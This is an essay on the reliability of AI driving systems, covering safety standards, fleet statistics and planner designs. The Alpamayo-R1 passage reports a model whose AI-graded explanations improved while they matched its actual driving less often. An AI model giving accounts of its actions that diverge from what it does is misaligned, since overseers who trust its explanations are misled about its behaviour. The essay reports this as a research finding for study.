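# Can AI Become Reliable Enough for Safety-Critical Driving and Other Critical Work?

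## The question and the terms needed to answer it

In automated driving, hardware and software do all the work of driving a road vehicle. Passengers in several American and Chinese cities can now hail a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat. The technology that replaces the driver, called an automated driving system, does all the driving within stated conditions and does not require a human to be ready to take over.

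Early driving software relied on rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as stopping at the line when the light is red. Current software depends far more on learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Tesla develops its driving technology with an end-to-end neural network trained on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. An end-to-end model is a single network that turns sensor data directly into a driving path or controls. Engineers don't write a rule telling such a network what to do about a mattress in the road. If the car steers round the mattress, it does so because of the network's training on other scenes.

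Some people conclude from this that AI will become reliable enough for work in which a failure can kill people. Others argue that nobody can predict the failures of a trained network well enough to trust it with such work.

### The optimistic argument and its weak step

Developers put the optimistic case in fairly plain terms. 刘 (2026), in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*, reports the view of Zhou Guang, chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepRoute.ai, that automated driving cannot depend for long on prior information and rules, and must in the end rest on models that keep getting better. Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), a quarterly filing by another Chinese company, has a bolder version. Training on human driving data builds basic skill, it claims, but only reinforcement learning, in which the software practises in simulation and adjusts to the results, can go beyond the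 limits of that data and solve the safety problems of the long tail. (The long tail is the very many kinds of event that are each rare but together matter for safety.) Both companies sell the technology, so these are statements of the argument and not evidence for it. In premises it runs roughly as follows:

1. Modern AI is not limited to rules that somebody wrote in advance.
2. Because it generalises from examples, it handles events that nobody anticipated.
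3. It is improving.
4. Therefore it will become reliable enough for driving, and for other work in which failure kills.

Hardly anyone disputes that learned software can act where no written rule applies, but that ability alone evidently does not make it good at handling rare events. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) turned dashcam videos of American road works into simulations and tested several planners on 2,201 of the scenes. A planner is the part of the software that chooses the car's path, and each one received perfect information about its surroundings. The purely learned planners, which had trained on ordinary driving, scored between 17.7 and 32.7 out of 100, while a rule-based planner scored 53.0. The best score, 57.5, came from a learned planner with a rule-based safety mechanism on top, and was still poor. These are research planners, not the software in commercial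 taxis, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest that training data with more road works would help the learned ones.

Even if the optimist is right about all three premises, the conclusion also requires that improvement reach the rare, lethal failures as well as the common ones, and that somebody can tell when it has gone far enough. The objection from unpredictability is directed at these two requirements. Its first part is a forecast that the failures remaining after years of improvement may be odd ones that more data barely reduces. Its second part is that even if failures did become rare enough, nobody could establish this beforehand, because nobody can list the inputs on which a trained network will go wrong. A person can reject the first part and still accept the second.

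Optimists can fairly reply that human drivers also fail unpredictably, yet societies license them based on a short test and a tolerable crash rate. If the software's measured crash rate is low enough, they argue, nobody needs to foresee each failure. Much of the dispute is over this argument, which holds to the extent that past crash rates predict future ones. Past rates are a weaker guide for software because developers keep changing it and a whole fleet runs the same version. One fault can therefore make many cars fail in the same way at once (a common-cause failure), whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes one at a time.

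### Capability, reliability and the cost of a failure

Engineers call a system mission-critical if its failure stops an organisation or operation from achieving its purpose, and safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people. The navigation computer of an unmanned space probe is only mission-critical, while train brakes and driverless taxis are both. A driverless taxi that stops at the kerb and strands its passenger has failed in its mission, but the same fault on a level crossing also endangers lives.

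A system is capable if it can do a task, and reliable if it does the task nearly every time. In everyday speech people don't distinguish the two, and a 99% success rate sounds high enough to count as both.

A 99% success rate per trip is poor for a taxi. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* reports that Waymo, the Google-owned company that leads the American market, has about 4,000 cars and provides more than half a million paid rides a week. That is about 18 rides per car per day. At a rounded 20 rides a day, a car that succeeds on 99% of its trips fails about once every five days, or 73 times a year. If failures are independent across trips, the chance of a day without one is 0.99 to the power of 20, about 82%, and the chance of a week without one is about 24%.

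At the same success rate, a fleet has more failures than a single car. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that California's regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. The table applies several hypothetical success rates to those rides.

| Trips without a failure | Failures per car per year, at 20 trips a day | Failures across 51,000 rides a day |
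|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73 | 510 a day |
| 99.9% | 7.3 | 51 a day |
| 99.99% | 0.73 | 5 a day |
| 99.999% | 0.07 | one every 2 days |
| 99.9999% | 0.007 | one every 20 days |

Failures fall by a factor of ten thousand from the top row to the bottom, while the success rate rises by less than one percentage point. That rise would be hard to see on a chart of average accuracy.

How bad each row is depends on what happens when the system fails. If a car gets stuck and needs a technician, failures at 99.99% reliability are a nuisance that a company can handle with enough staff. But if each failure injures someone, even the bottom row means about 18 injuries a year in one state. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. It explains that most of their failures are benign but a few are catastrophic, and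 that average accuracy conceals this pattern.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents become more reliable as they become more capable. They gave 15 language models the same tasks repeatedly, injected faults, reworded the instructions, and compared each model's stated confidence with its results. Over 24 months of model releases, capability improved greatly but reliability improved only slightly. One of their measures of reliability is consistency, which can differ between equally accurate agents. If an agent succeeds at a task with frequency *p*, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its overall consistency is the average over all tasks. An agent that always completes the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth has an accuracy of 90% and a consistency of 1. An agent that completes each of the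 ten tasks nine times in ten also has an accuracy of 90%, but its consistency is 0.64.

An operator can keep the consistent agent away from the one task it cannot do, but has no such remedy for the erratic agent. This is why Rabanser and colleagues prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. As a general rule, that seems too strong for driving. Predictability is useful when someone can act on it, but it does not help a pedestrian who is hit anyway. The result also concerns agents that edit code or manage databases, which are very different from cars. It therefore weakens the general inference from "improving" to "reliable" but does not show how well a particular taxi drives.

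### Levels of automation, and the conditions a system is built for

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At level 0 the human drives, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. Level 1 software helps with either steering or speed. Level 2 software handles both at once, but the human must watch the road throughout and remains the driver. At level 3 the software drives by itself in certain conditions, and a human must take over when it asks. At level 4 nobody has to take over: within its conditions the system does all the driving, and if it cannot go on it brings the car to a safe stop. Level 5 would do the same wherever a human could drive. (SAE applies the term "automated driving system" from level 3 upwards. The dispute over driverless cars concerns level 4.)

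The difference between level 2 and level 4 matters more than any other on this scale, and the marketing of driving software tends to blur it. In a level 2 car, the software assists a human driver who, if attentive, corrects its errors, so the car's crash record measures the human and the software together. Such a car might have a tolerable crash record even if its software made a dangerous mistake every few days. In a level 4 car, the same mistake goes uncorrected unless the system itself has a fallback. A person elsewhere may advise the car, which the industry calls remote assistance, but does not steer it.

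Mileage claims need careful reading because they may include supervised driving. Tesla announced in December 2026 that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving. Waymo publishes rider-only miles, which exclude any trip with a human driver in the car or at remote controls.

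A Level 4 system drives itself only within its operational design domain, the set of roads, places, speeds and weather for which its developer designed it. Waymo's commercial service, for example, included freeways in five markets until November 2026. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reported that the company withdrew from freeways everywhere that month. Operators can limit the domain to avoid predictable failures, for instance by keeping the cars in the depot when it snows if the software drives badly in snow. Limiting the domain helps less with problems that come up within it during a trip, such as a lane that a road crew has recently closed.

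### Three kinds of unexpected event

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows why the long tail of rare events causes so much trouble. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd event, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. One of them will then occur about every 10,000 miles, so a large fleet will meet several a day. After 271 million miles, about what Waymo has driven without a human driver, the fleet will have met a typical kind two or three times. But by chance it will never have met some 660 of the kinds, and one of those will still turn up about every 150,000 miles. More driving would reduce the number of unseen kinds but never quite eliminate them.

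The events in the tail also differ in what a developer can do about them. Some are **rare but foreseen**, such as road works, a driver on the wrong side of the road, or police officers holding back traffic. Engineers know that these happen, so they can write a rule, collect examples or stage a test. The events are still hard to handle, and Ghosh and colleagues describe road works as a persistent failure for commercial systems even in 2026.

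Other events are **unforeseen but resemble the training data**. Engineers may never have thought of a pedestrian in an inflatable dinosaur costume, but a network trained on people with umbrellas, prams and large boxes may well still treat the dinosaur as a person. Rules written in advance usually don't help in such cases, and the optimistic argument is most convincing here. But the network's success depends on resemblance in the features it uses, which may not be the ones a human would notice.

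Other events are **new in kind**, meaning that nothing in the training data indicates the right response. For example, a city might introduce a signal whose meaning can't be inferred from earlier signals, or a road might begin to sink under the traffic. Often the best the system can do is detect that something is wrong and stop, though sometimes stopping is the wrong response.

Whether an event resembles the training data or is new in kind depends on the particular system and its training, and people often learn which it was afterwards. As a result, people who disagree about reliability are often arguing about different kinds of event. A video of a car coping with something bizarre is evidence about events that resemble the training data. Sceptics worry mainly about events that are new in kind, and more videos like this can't resolve that worry.

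### Who operates driverless cars in late 2026

Waymo, which has the longest published record, reports 271.3 million rider-only miles up to the end of June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Over those miles, it reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Its weekly paid rides rose from about 50,000 in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and it now serves 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Its fleet size of 4,000 is less certain because the figure comes from unnamed people familiar with the company's plans, who also say that Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027.

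Tesla's driverless fleet has grown quickly from a small base. According to 刘, only about 20 of its cars were running without supervision in June 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that by 17 November Tesla had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless operation in Texas, compared with Waymo's 1,321, but warns that a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders. Miles driven are a better guide to exposure. Tesla's own first safety report lists 608,130 miles in Dallas with no safety monitor between late January and mid-October, second only to its total in Austin.

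In China, Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year. Baidu (2026) says its Apollo Go service is in 30 cities, though it is still testing in some of them, including London and Hong Kong. Apollo Go's cars drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, but Baidu does not separate driverless from supervised driving. The fleets cannot be ranked on these figures because rides, registered vehicles and autonomous kilometres measure different things, and nearly all the numbers come from the companies themselves.

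### Four kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence can help in judging whether such systems are reliable enough. The first is the road record, which compares their crashes per mile with those of human drivers. It includes whatever situations the cars happened to encounter, and evidence about the rarest and worst outcomes builds up slowly. The second is testing, in simulation or on closed tracks, which can produce a rare event on demand if somebody has thought of it or recorded it. The third is a safety case, a structured argument for why a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with support for each claim. The fourth is monitoring after the cars enter service, which can reveal a failure that the developer missed, usually after it has happened on the road.

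## How safe a driving system must be

Evidence can show that a driving system is reliable enough only after someone has decided how safe it must be. Lawmakers and engineers have proposed several standards, and a fleet can meet one while badly failing another.

### Better than the average human driver

The simplest standard is that the software should crash less often than the average human driver. The rationale is that each mile driven by a safer driver instead of a more dangerous one lowers the expected number of deaths. *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation by Britain's Department for Transport, reports that when the law reform commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland consulted on the question, every respondent agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general. They disagreed only about how much safer.

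But the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or distracted. A sober taxi driver is probably safer than that, so a robotaxi that merely beats the average could be less safe for a passenger than an ordinary taxi. The average also varies by year and state. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the American road-safety regulator, gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, compared with 1.38 in 2021. A car 10% safer than the average driver of 2021 would have a rate of 1.24, which is worse than the average driver of 2025. State rates in 2025 ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. Anyone applying this standard therefore has to decide which drivers, places and years to use for comparison.

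### The careful and competent driver

British law sets a standard above the average human driver. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer with the vehicles than without them. The section was still not in force in August 2026, but in June the Department for Transport published draft principles that set the careful and competent driver as the minimum standard.

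The department mainly argues that a competent and careful driver is better than the average one, who may have the skills but is not always careful. It also wants to match a draft United Nations regulation, expected in early 2027 if adopted, which would require safety at least equal to that of a "competent and careful human driver". The department adds that a higher standard has no agreed definition and would delay vehicles that could save lives. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the competent and careful standard was unambitious for a machine and not especially high even for a human.

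The bigger difficulty for a judge is that nobody knows the crash rate of careful and competent drivers, because crash records don't sort drivers by how careful they usually are. The department therefore defines the standard by how such a driver behaves. Its ten draft principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, behaving predictably, and interacting safely with emergency services. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems, using as its benchmark a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

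The department considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results, collision rates differ between types of road, and some police forces have supplied unreliable data. Collision counts also arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

These are good reasons, but the department is still inferring that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will, collectively, be as safe as those drivers. That inference is reasonable for humans, because a person who notices hazards on a test route will usually notice them elsewhere. It is less secure for a learned system. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, training on ordinary driving did not prepare the planners for road works. The behavioural test therefore also needs a measure of actual harm.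 The Act's second aim calls for one, although results will be available only after the vehicles are in service.

### Total harm and unreasonable risk

Engineers say a system has a positive risk balance if it causes no more harm overall than the human driving it replaces. This standard counts every life equally and doesn't require perfection. The safety engineer Koopman points out in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that in practice it is close to "better than average", because people usually calculate it by dividing incidents by miles.

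But total harm can rise even when harm per mile falls. Koopman expects cheaper rides to increase the miles people travel. If the death rate per mile fell by 10% but miles rose by 15%, deaths would rise by 3.5%. Passengers who switch from public transport to robotaxis could also face greater risk, even if the robotaxis are safer than human-driven cars.

The comparison is also easy to bias. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering baseline. A company might count only the crashes for which its car was mostly at fault, or compare its record in easy driving conditions with an average that includes hard ones.

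The car industry's own standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) explain in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* that a developer meets this definition by reducing the remaining risk to a level that society accepts. The definition does not specify that level. It works best for specific faults, such as brakes that fade or a car that drives into flood water. A regulator can demand a recall for such a fault without waiting for it to show up in the national death rate. A recall is a formal report of a safety defect and its remedy, which may be a software update.

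It fails to catch mediocre driving that isn't caused by a particular fault. Koopman imagines a city whose cars all drive as well as an average 18-year-old. They miss subtle cues and rely too much on quick reactions, but no engineer can identify a defect. The roads might become more dangerous than they are today without giving grounds for a recall.

### Aviation's one-in-a-billion target

Aircraft engineers use fixed limits on how often failures may occur, not a human benchmark. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, sets stricter limits for failures with worse consequences. A failure that significantly reduces safety margins may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a failure that seriously injures or kills a few people. For a catastrophic failure, which normally destroys the aircraft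 and kills many people, the limit is about once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause one.

Human driving causes deaths at roughly 300 times the last of these rates, the aviation figure. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study from the American research institute RAND, used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 30 miles per hour, that distance takes about 3.33 million hours, so the rate is 0.327 deaths per million hours, or about 3.3 per 10 million. The 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is 330 times the aviation figure. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) estimates a rate of 1.02 for January to June 2026, which is 306 times the aviation figure, though first-half rates tend to be lower than full-year rates.

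The factor of 300 is misleading because the aviation target applies to each type of catastrophic failure separately. The magazine Vertical traces the target to the 1970s, when aircraft had about four accidents per million flight hours worldwide. Aircraft systems were assumed to cause a tenth of these, or four per 10 million hours, and the goal became less than one per 10 million hours for all systems together. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, if a large aircraft has 100 types of failure that can cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that total, or one accident per billion hours. Human driving is only about 3.3 times worse than the goal for all systems together.

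Even this smaller ratio compares unlike things. The road figure counts deaths from every cause, including drunkenness and speeding. The aviation goal counts accidents due to equipment, each of which can kill hundreds of people, and leaves out most pilot error. It is also a design goal that engineers support largely by analysis, whereas NHTSA estimates actual deaths. The hourly road figure also depends on the assumed speed and would double at 60 miles per hour.

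Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025, or 111 billion hours at 30 miles per hour. If driving had met the aviation target, taken as one death per billion hours, 111 people would have died instead of the estimated 36,640. A regulator who insisted on that rate would keep out cars that miss it but could still save many thousands of lives a year. The target would also be hard to apply, because aircraft engineers can list the ways a hydraulic system breaks and estimate how often each part fails, but nobody has such a list for a large neural network. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, and relies on a disciplined development process to limit design errors in them. The parts of the aviation approach that carry over best are the rules that no single fault may cause a catastrophe and that failures with worse consequences must be rarer.

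### The case for deploying early

People go on dying in ordinary crashes while developers work to meet any strict standard. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to estimate how many lives this delay would lose in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, they compared 500 scenarios under policies that let automated cars onto the market when they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Their model calculates each scenario's deaths year by year from assumptions about matters such as traffic growth, the safety of human-driven cars, and the spread and improvement of automated ones.

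Canadian Underwriter reported in *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* that the 10% policy saved more lives than waiting in nearly all conditions in the short term and in all conditions in the long term. The difference was thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

A 10% improvement can't produce numbers of that size by itself. If cars exactly 10% safer than average had driven every American mile in 2025, they would have saved about 3,700 lives, or about 110,000 over 30 years at the same rate. The rest of the benefit has to come from cars that keep improving after their release, and from an early start that puts more of them on the road. The model does not predict either. RAND states that users supply the assumptions, and RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), an online version of the model, calls the forces involved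 "deeply uncertain". Agreement among 500 runs of one model is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem.

If improvement stalls, the benefit of early release shrinks, and it could even become a loss if the cars are not really 10% safer. This is very hard to know at release because demonstrating a death rate takes at least hundreds of millions of miles of driving, according to Kalra and Paddock. An early disaster could also set the technology back. Cruise, an American robotaxi company, had to shut down its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, even though it claimed a large safety advantage based on its data, according to an interview in the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International.

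Kalra and Groves's argument against demanding near-perfection is still strong. In late 2026 it matters most for newcomers, because Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury-causing crashes would exceed even the 75% threshold if deaths fell by the same proportion.

### Harms that an average leaves out

Koopman agrees that driverless cars needn't be perfect and that they must be safer than human drivers on average, but he argues that a better average isn't enough. In one of his examples, driverless cars replace every human driver and American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that had just run red lights. Few people would call that acceptably safe. In a second example, robotaxi passengers face no risk at all while the risk to pedestrians triples. Total deaths fall again, but the system protects people who can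 afford the ride by endangering people who can't.

The examples are extreme, and Koopman says he doesn't expect the school-crossing one to happen, but they show that overall safety can improve while some people become much worse off. He calls such concentrations of harm "risk hot spots", and they need not involve injuries. Robotaxis have already blocked fire engines, passed stopped school buses and driven against traffic.

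Koopman also objects to leaving out crashes that were the other driver's fault. If a human runs a red light and hits a robotaxi, the robotaxi is not to blame, but it may have detected the other car in time to stop and failed to do so. He would ask whether a skilled, defensive human driver could have avoided the crash. This is a better question for safety, since an avoidable crash injures people whoever is at fault.

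Someone who judges safety by the average could reply that the 30,000 people saved in the school-crossing example have families too, and that they would die if the cars were banned. This is a strong objection if the only options are to accept the fleet as it is or to ban it, but usually there is a third. Ten thousand deaths with the same cause point to a specific fault, and the operator can repair it or keep the cars away from schools until it has. Koopman is less convincing when he switches between what is acceptably safe and what the public will accept. These can differ, because the public can reject a safe system after a frightening headline or accept a dangerous one that has become familiar.

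### What the public asks for

Six recent workshops, commissioned by Britain's Department for Transport and held in three places, give a rough idea of what people want. Participants expressed moderate support for the careful and competent standard, and support grew when they learned that it requires better driving than the average driver's. They described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and seldom in terms of crash statistics. One participant suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

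In an earlier government consultation on the same standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% were against. Opponents included people who wanted a more ambitious standard and people who doubted that the vehicles could meet even this one. In a survey by the consultancy DG Cities, safety was not a priority for many respondents, but the survey found that a standard above the careful and competent driver could raise support significantly.

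Workshops are small, people choose whether to answer a consultation, and none of these findings establishes how many times safer than a human driver a driverless car would have to be. They do suggest that many people want driverless cars to be safer than the average driver, and that a good crash rate would not reassure them if the cars visibly drove badly.

### A standard in several parts

If each standard omits something that another covers, it makes sense to combine them. Koopman and Widen propose six criteria that a vehicle must meet at once, ranging from a positive risk balance to ethical and equity concerns. Koopman's own list sets a minimum for each concern, and exceeding one minimum does not make up for falling short of another. A shorter, four-part version covers the main cases.

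| Part | A fleet passes if | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm | it causes fewer deaths and injuries than human drivers would on the same roads | every car drives like an average 18-year-old |
| Harm to each group | no group of road users faces a higher risk than human drivers pose to it | passengers are safer but pedestrian deaths triple |
| Obedience to safety laws | it breaks them only where a reasonable driver would | cars pass stopped school buses but have not yet hit anyone |
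| No known unfixed defect | the operator has repaired each known dangerous fault, or keeps the cars out of the conditions that trigger it | cars occasionally drive into flood water |

Total harm should include crashes that were someone else's fault, and a judge should check whether cheap rides have added traffic. The groups should include at least pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children and the occupants of other vehicles. The table is stricter here than the British draft, which rules out only a "disproportionate increase" in risk to any group. The exception for reasonable law-breaking allows a car to cross a solid line to get round a crash. A crash that a careful and competent driver would have avoided counts towards total harm and is also a reason to look for a defect.

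Whoever judges a driving system needs three possible verdicts on each part: passed, failed and not yet shown. Deaths are so rare per mile that the verdict on fatal harm will stay "not yet shown" for a long time after a new fleet starts driving, as will the verdict on harm to small groups. Running red lights and passing stopped school buses can be much more frequent, so a bad fleet may fail on those within weeks.

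Kalra and Groves would worry, with some reason, that four requirements would cause more delay than one. The delay is smaller if a fleet is restricted only in the conditions where it fails. A fleet that mishandles flooded roads, for example, would only have to stop operating in heavy rain. A fleet that fails the requirement on total harm can't be restricted this way unless its crashes cluster in particular conditions.

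## How driving software handles events nobody programmed

An operator can keep its driverless cars out of bad conditions only when it can foresee those conditions. It can't foresee when a police officer will step into a junction after a crash and wave traffic through a red light. This can happen at any junction, and the right response is to break a rule that holds almost everywhere else. The car's response depends on how its developers built the software, and developers have tried several quite different designs.

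### Rules and cost functions

The older design splits driving into separate jobs. Perception software finds the objects around the car and measures their positions and speeds, and prediction software estimates where each will go in the next few seconds. A planner then generates many possible paths and picks one. Engineers decide what information passes between the stages. For another vehicle, this might include its type, its speed and whether its turn signal is on, according to Understanding AI's December 2025 explainer *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

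Many planners choose with a cost function, a formula that adds up everything bad about a path. A very simple one, with invented weights, would be:

cost = 1,000 × (red lights crossed) + 500 × (probability of a collision) + 1 × (seconds of delay)

The planner takes the path with the lowest total. At a red light with 40 seconds to run, waiting adds 40 and crossing adds at least 1,000, so the car waits. When an officer waves it on, these numbers stay the same, because the record lists the officer as a pedestrian standing 12 metres ahead and has no field for a gesture. The car stays where it is, and a queue builds up behind it.

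Adjusting the weights doesn't solve this. If engineers cut the red-light penalty to 30, the car would obey the officer, but it would also run ordinary red lights whenever the wait was long. They need a new variable, so they build a detector for police uniforms and hand signals and write a rule that a beckoning officer overrides the light. The rule fails when an officer wears a plain raincoat or waves to the next lane, or when the person waving is a bystander trying to help. Each case needs another rule that fits with all the earlier ones. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that nobody can simply list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

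If driving software has no variable for an officer's hand signals, the car may wait too long, which is mostly a nuisance. But if the light is green and the officer holds up a palm, the software will drive the car into the junction.

One large advantage of the older design is that engineers can trace a mistake to a particular rule or a missing field. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that the company used this design because it was much easier to debug, but gave it up because human values proved very difficult to put into code.

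### Learning the whole task from recordings

An end-to-end model does without the hand-written records. Developers train it mainly by imitation, on recordings of human driving. Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *SteerVLA*, express the aim of this training as finding the settings θ that maximise the average of

log π_θ(*A* | *o*, *ℓ*)

Here *o* is the sensor data at some moment, *ℓ* is a route instruction such as "turn left in 50 m", and *A* is the series of moves the human driver made next. π_θ is the probability that the network, with settings θ, assigns to those moves. Training adjusts the settings to make the human's moves as probable as possible, averaged over all the recordings.

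With this method, nobody has to define a gesture. If drivers in the recordings moved off when officers waved, the network can learn the connection from the images. But training averages errors over all the scenes, so rare ones have little influence. Suppose the recordings include 100,000 ordinary stops at red lights and 50 scenes in which an officer waved the driver through. A network that ignores officers would still be right in 99.95% of these scenes. The network may also learn a shortcut, such as moving off when the car in front does. This works in the middle of a queue, but it fails for the first car at the line and is dangerous if the car in front is running the light.

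*Alpamayo-R1* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip maker Nvidia, describes end-to-end models trained to imitate human drivers as brittle in rare and dangerous scenes, where examples are sparse and the models capture little of why the drivers acted as they did.

### Models that state a reason before they drive

One response is to start with a network that has wider knowledge. Developers train vision-language models on huge collections of images and text so that the models can answer questions about a picture. A vision-language-action model adds an output for driving to this type of network.

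Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 takes in images from two front cameras and a record of the car's recent motion, then generates a text of about 40 word fragments that states a driving decision and the visible evidence for it. A smaller attached network uses the images, the motion record and the text to produce a path of 64 points covering roughly the next six seconds. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds on an Nvidia workstation processor, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels 1.3 metres. Generating the text takes 70 of those milliseconds.

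In the officer scene, the text might be "officer is directing traffic through the junction, proceed slowly", followed by a path across the line despite the red light. The driving recordings don't need to contain many such scenes, because pictures and descriptions of traffic police are common on the internet. Engineers can also read the text when the car does the wrong thing.

But the text is not always a good guide to the driving. After Alpamayo-R1 was trained by imitation, the manoeuvre it described matched the path it produced only about 62% of the time. Wang and colleagues then rewarded the model for better explanations, as graded by another AI model. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the match between text and path fell to 53% and the paths became slightly less accurate. Judging this version by its explanations would have wrongly suggested that its driving was improving.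 The match rose to 85% only after they rewarded it directly.

Gao and colleagues separate the two jobs more strictly. In SteerVLA, one model examines the scene and issues a detailed instruction, such as to slow down and move slightly right before stopping. A second model turns the instruction into a path without receiving the reasoning behind it. In the example of the officer, the instruction might be to cross slowly while watching for side traffic. Each decision takes 2.51 seconds on the researchers' hardware, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels 34 metres in that time. The delay causes no trouble in a simulator, which can pause while the software computes, and the researchers have not yet tried to shorten it.

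### Waymo's hybrid and its separate check

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a system that combines several of these ideas. A sensor fusion encoder merges camera, radar and lidar readings (lidar measures distance with lasers) and quickly locates the objects around the car. A vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini interprets the camera images more slowly. Both feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path.

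Waymo trains these parts together, so an error in the final path leads to corrections throughout the network, as in an end-to-end model. Unlike a pure end-to-end model, the network also outputs an explicit list of objects and road features, which other software can use for checking. The network in the car is a smaller copy of a much larger one that could not run fast enough on board. Waymo claims that the copy keeps the larger model's superior performance. Tests of that claim would be most useful on rare scenes, because a copy could lose the ability to handle some of them with almost no effect on its average score.

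The company's example of a rare event is a burning vehicle. The lane beside it may be clear, so software that checked only for free space would drive past. The vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route because of the fire. In the officer scene, the encoder would locate the officer, the wreck and the cross traffic, while the slower vision-language model interpreted the hand signals. The decoder would then propose a slow path through the junction. If a cyclist suddenly appeared, the car could react using the fast encoder alone.

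Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a post from August 2026, also uses an officer's hand signals at a collision to explain the design. It claims that vision-language models are too slow to control a car and judge space too poorly to do so on their own. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Motional, another driverless-car developer, supports the point about space. It tested such models on rare driving scenes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 69% of multiple-choice questions about the geometry of a scene, but gave an object's coordinates correctly only 2.4% of the time. Special training raised the best model to 52%. The point about speed is weaker, since Alpamayo-R1 produces its text and path in a tenth of a second.

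Before the car follows a path, a separate validation layer checks the path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks it if it breaks a limit or risks a collision. The officer waving the car through a red light shows how hard such a check is to design. If the check treats a red light as an absolute limit, it rejects the correct path and the car stays at the line, as it would with earlier rule-based software. If the check allows an exception for officers, it has to recognise them and interpret their signals, which takes the same sort of learned judgement that it is supposed to check. Waymo says that the layer is itself AI-based and uses reinforcement learning, which suggests the second design, but does not explain how the layer handles lawful exceptions.

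Waymo also calls the layer independent. How independent it is depends on its inputs, and Waymo writes that the world decoder supplies signals for the validation. If the encoder misses a pedestrian and the check works from the same list of objects, both will treat the path as clear. A check of this type should be good at catching a bad path through a scene that the car has perceived correctly. It can do much less about a scene that the car has misperceived. (Beyond the check, the car still has fallbacks such as a safe stop and remote assistance.)

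### How learning reaches beyond its examples

Learned software can handle a scene it has never encountered partly because it represents every scene using shared features. Understanding AI describes a technique from Waymo's research in which the network turns each object into a list of numbers and learns what the numbers should represent. For a pedestrian, some of them might encode the position of the head, arms and legs. An officer in an unfamiliar uniform then gets much the same numbers as officers in the training data, so the software responds to a raised arm in the same way.

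Training on internet data gives driving software knowledge that a fleet of cars is unlikely to collect. A driver may never pass a burning lorry, for example, but many texts and pictures link fire with danger.

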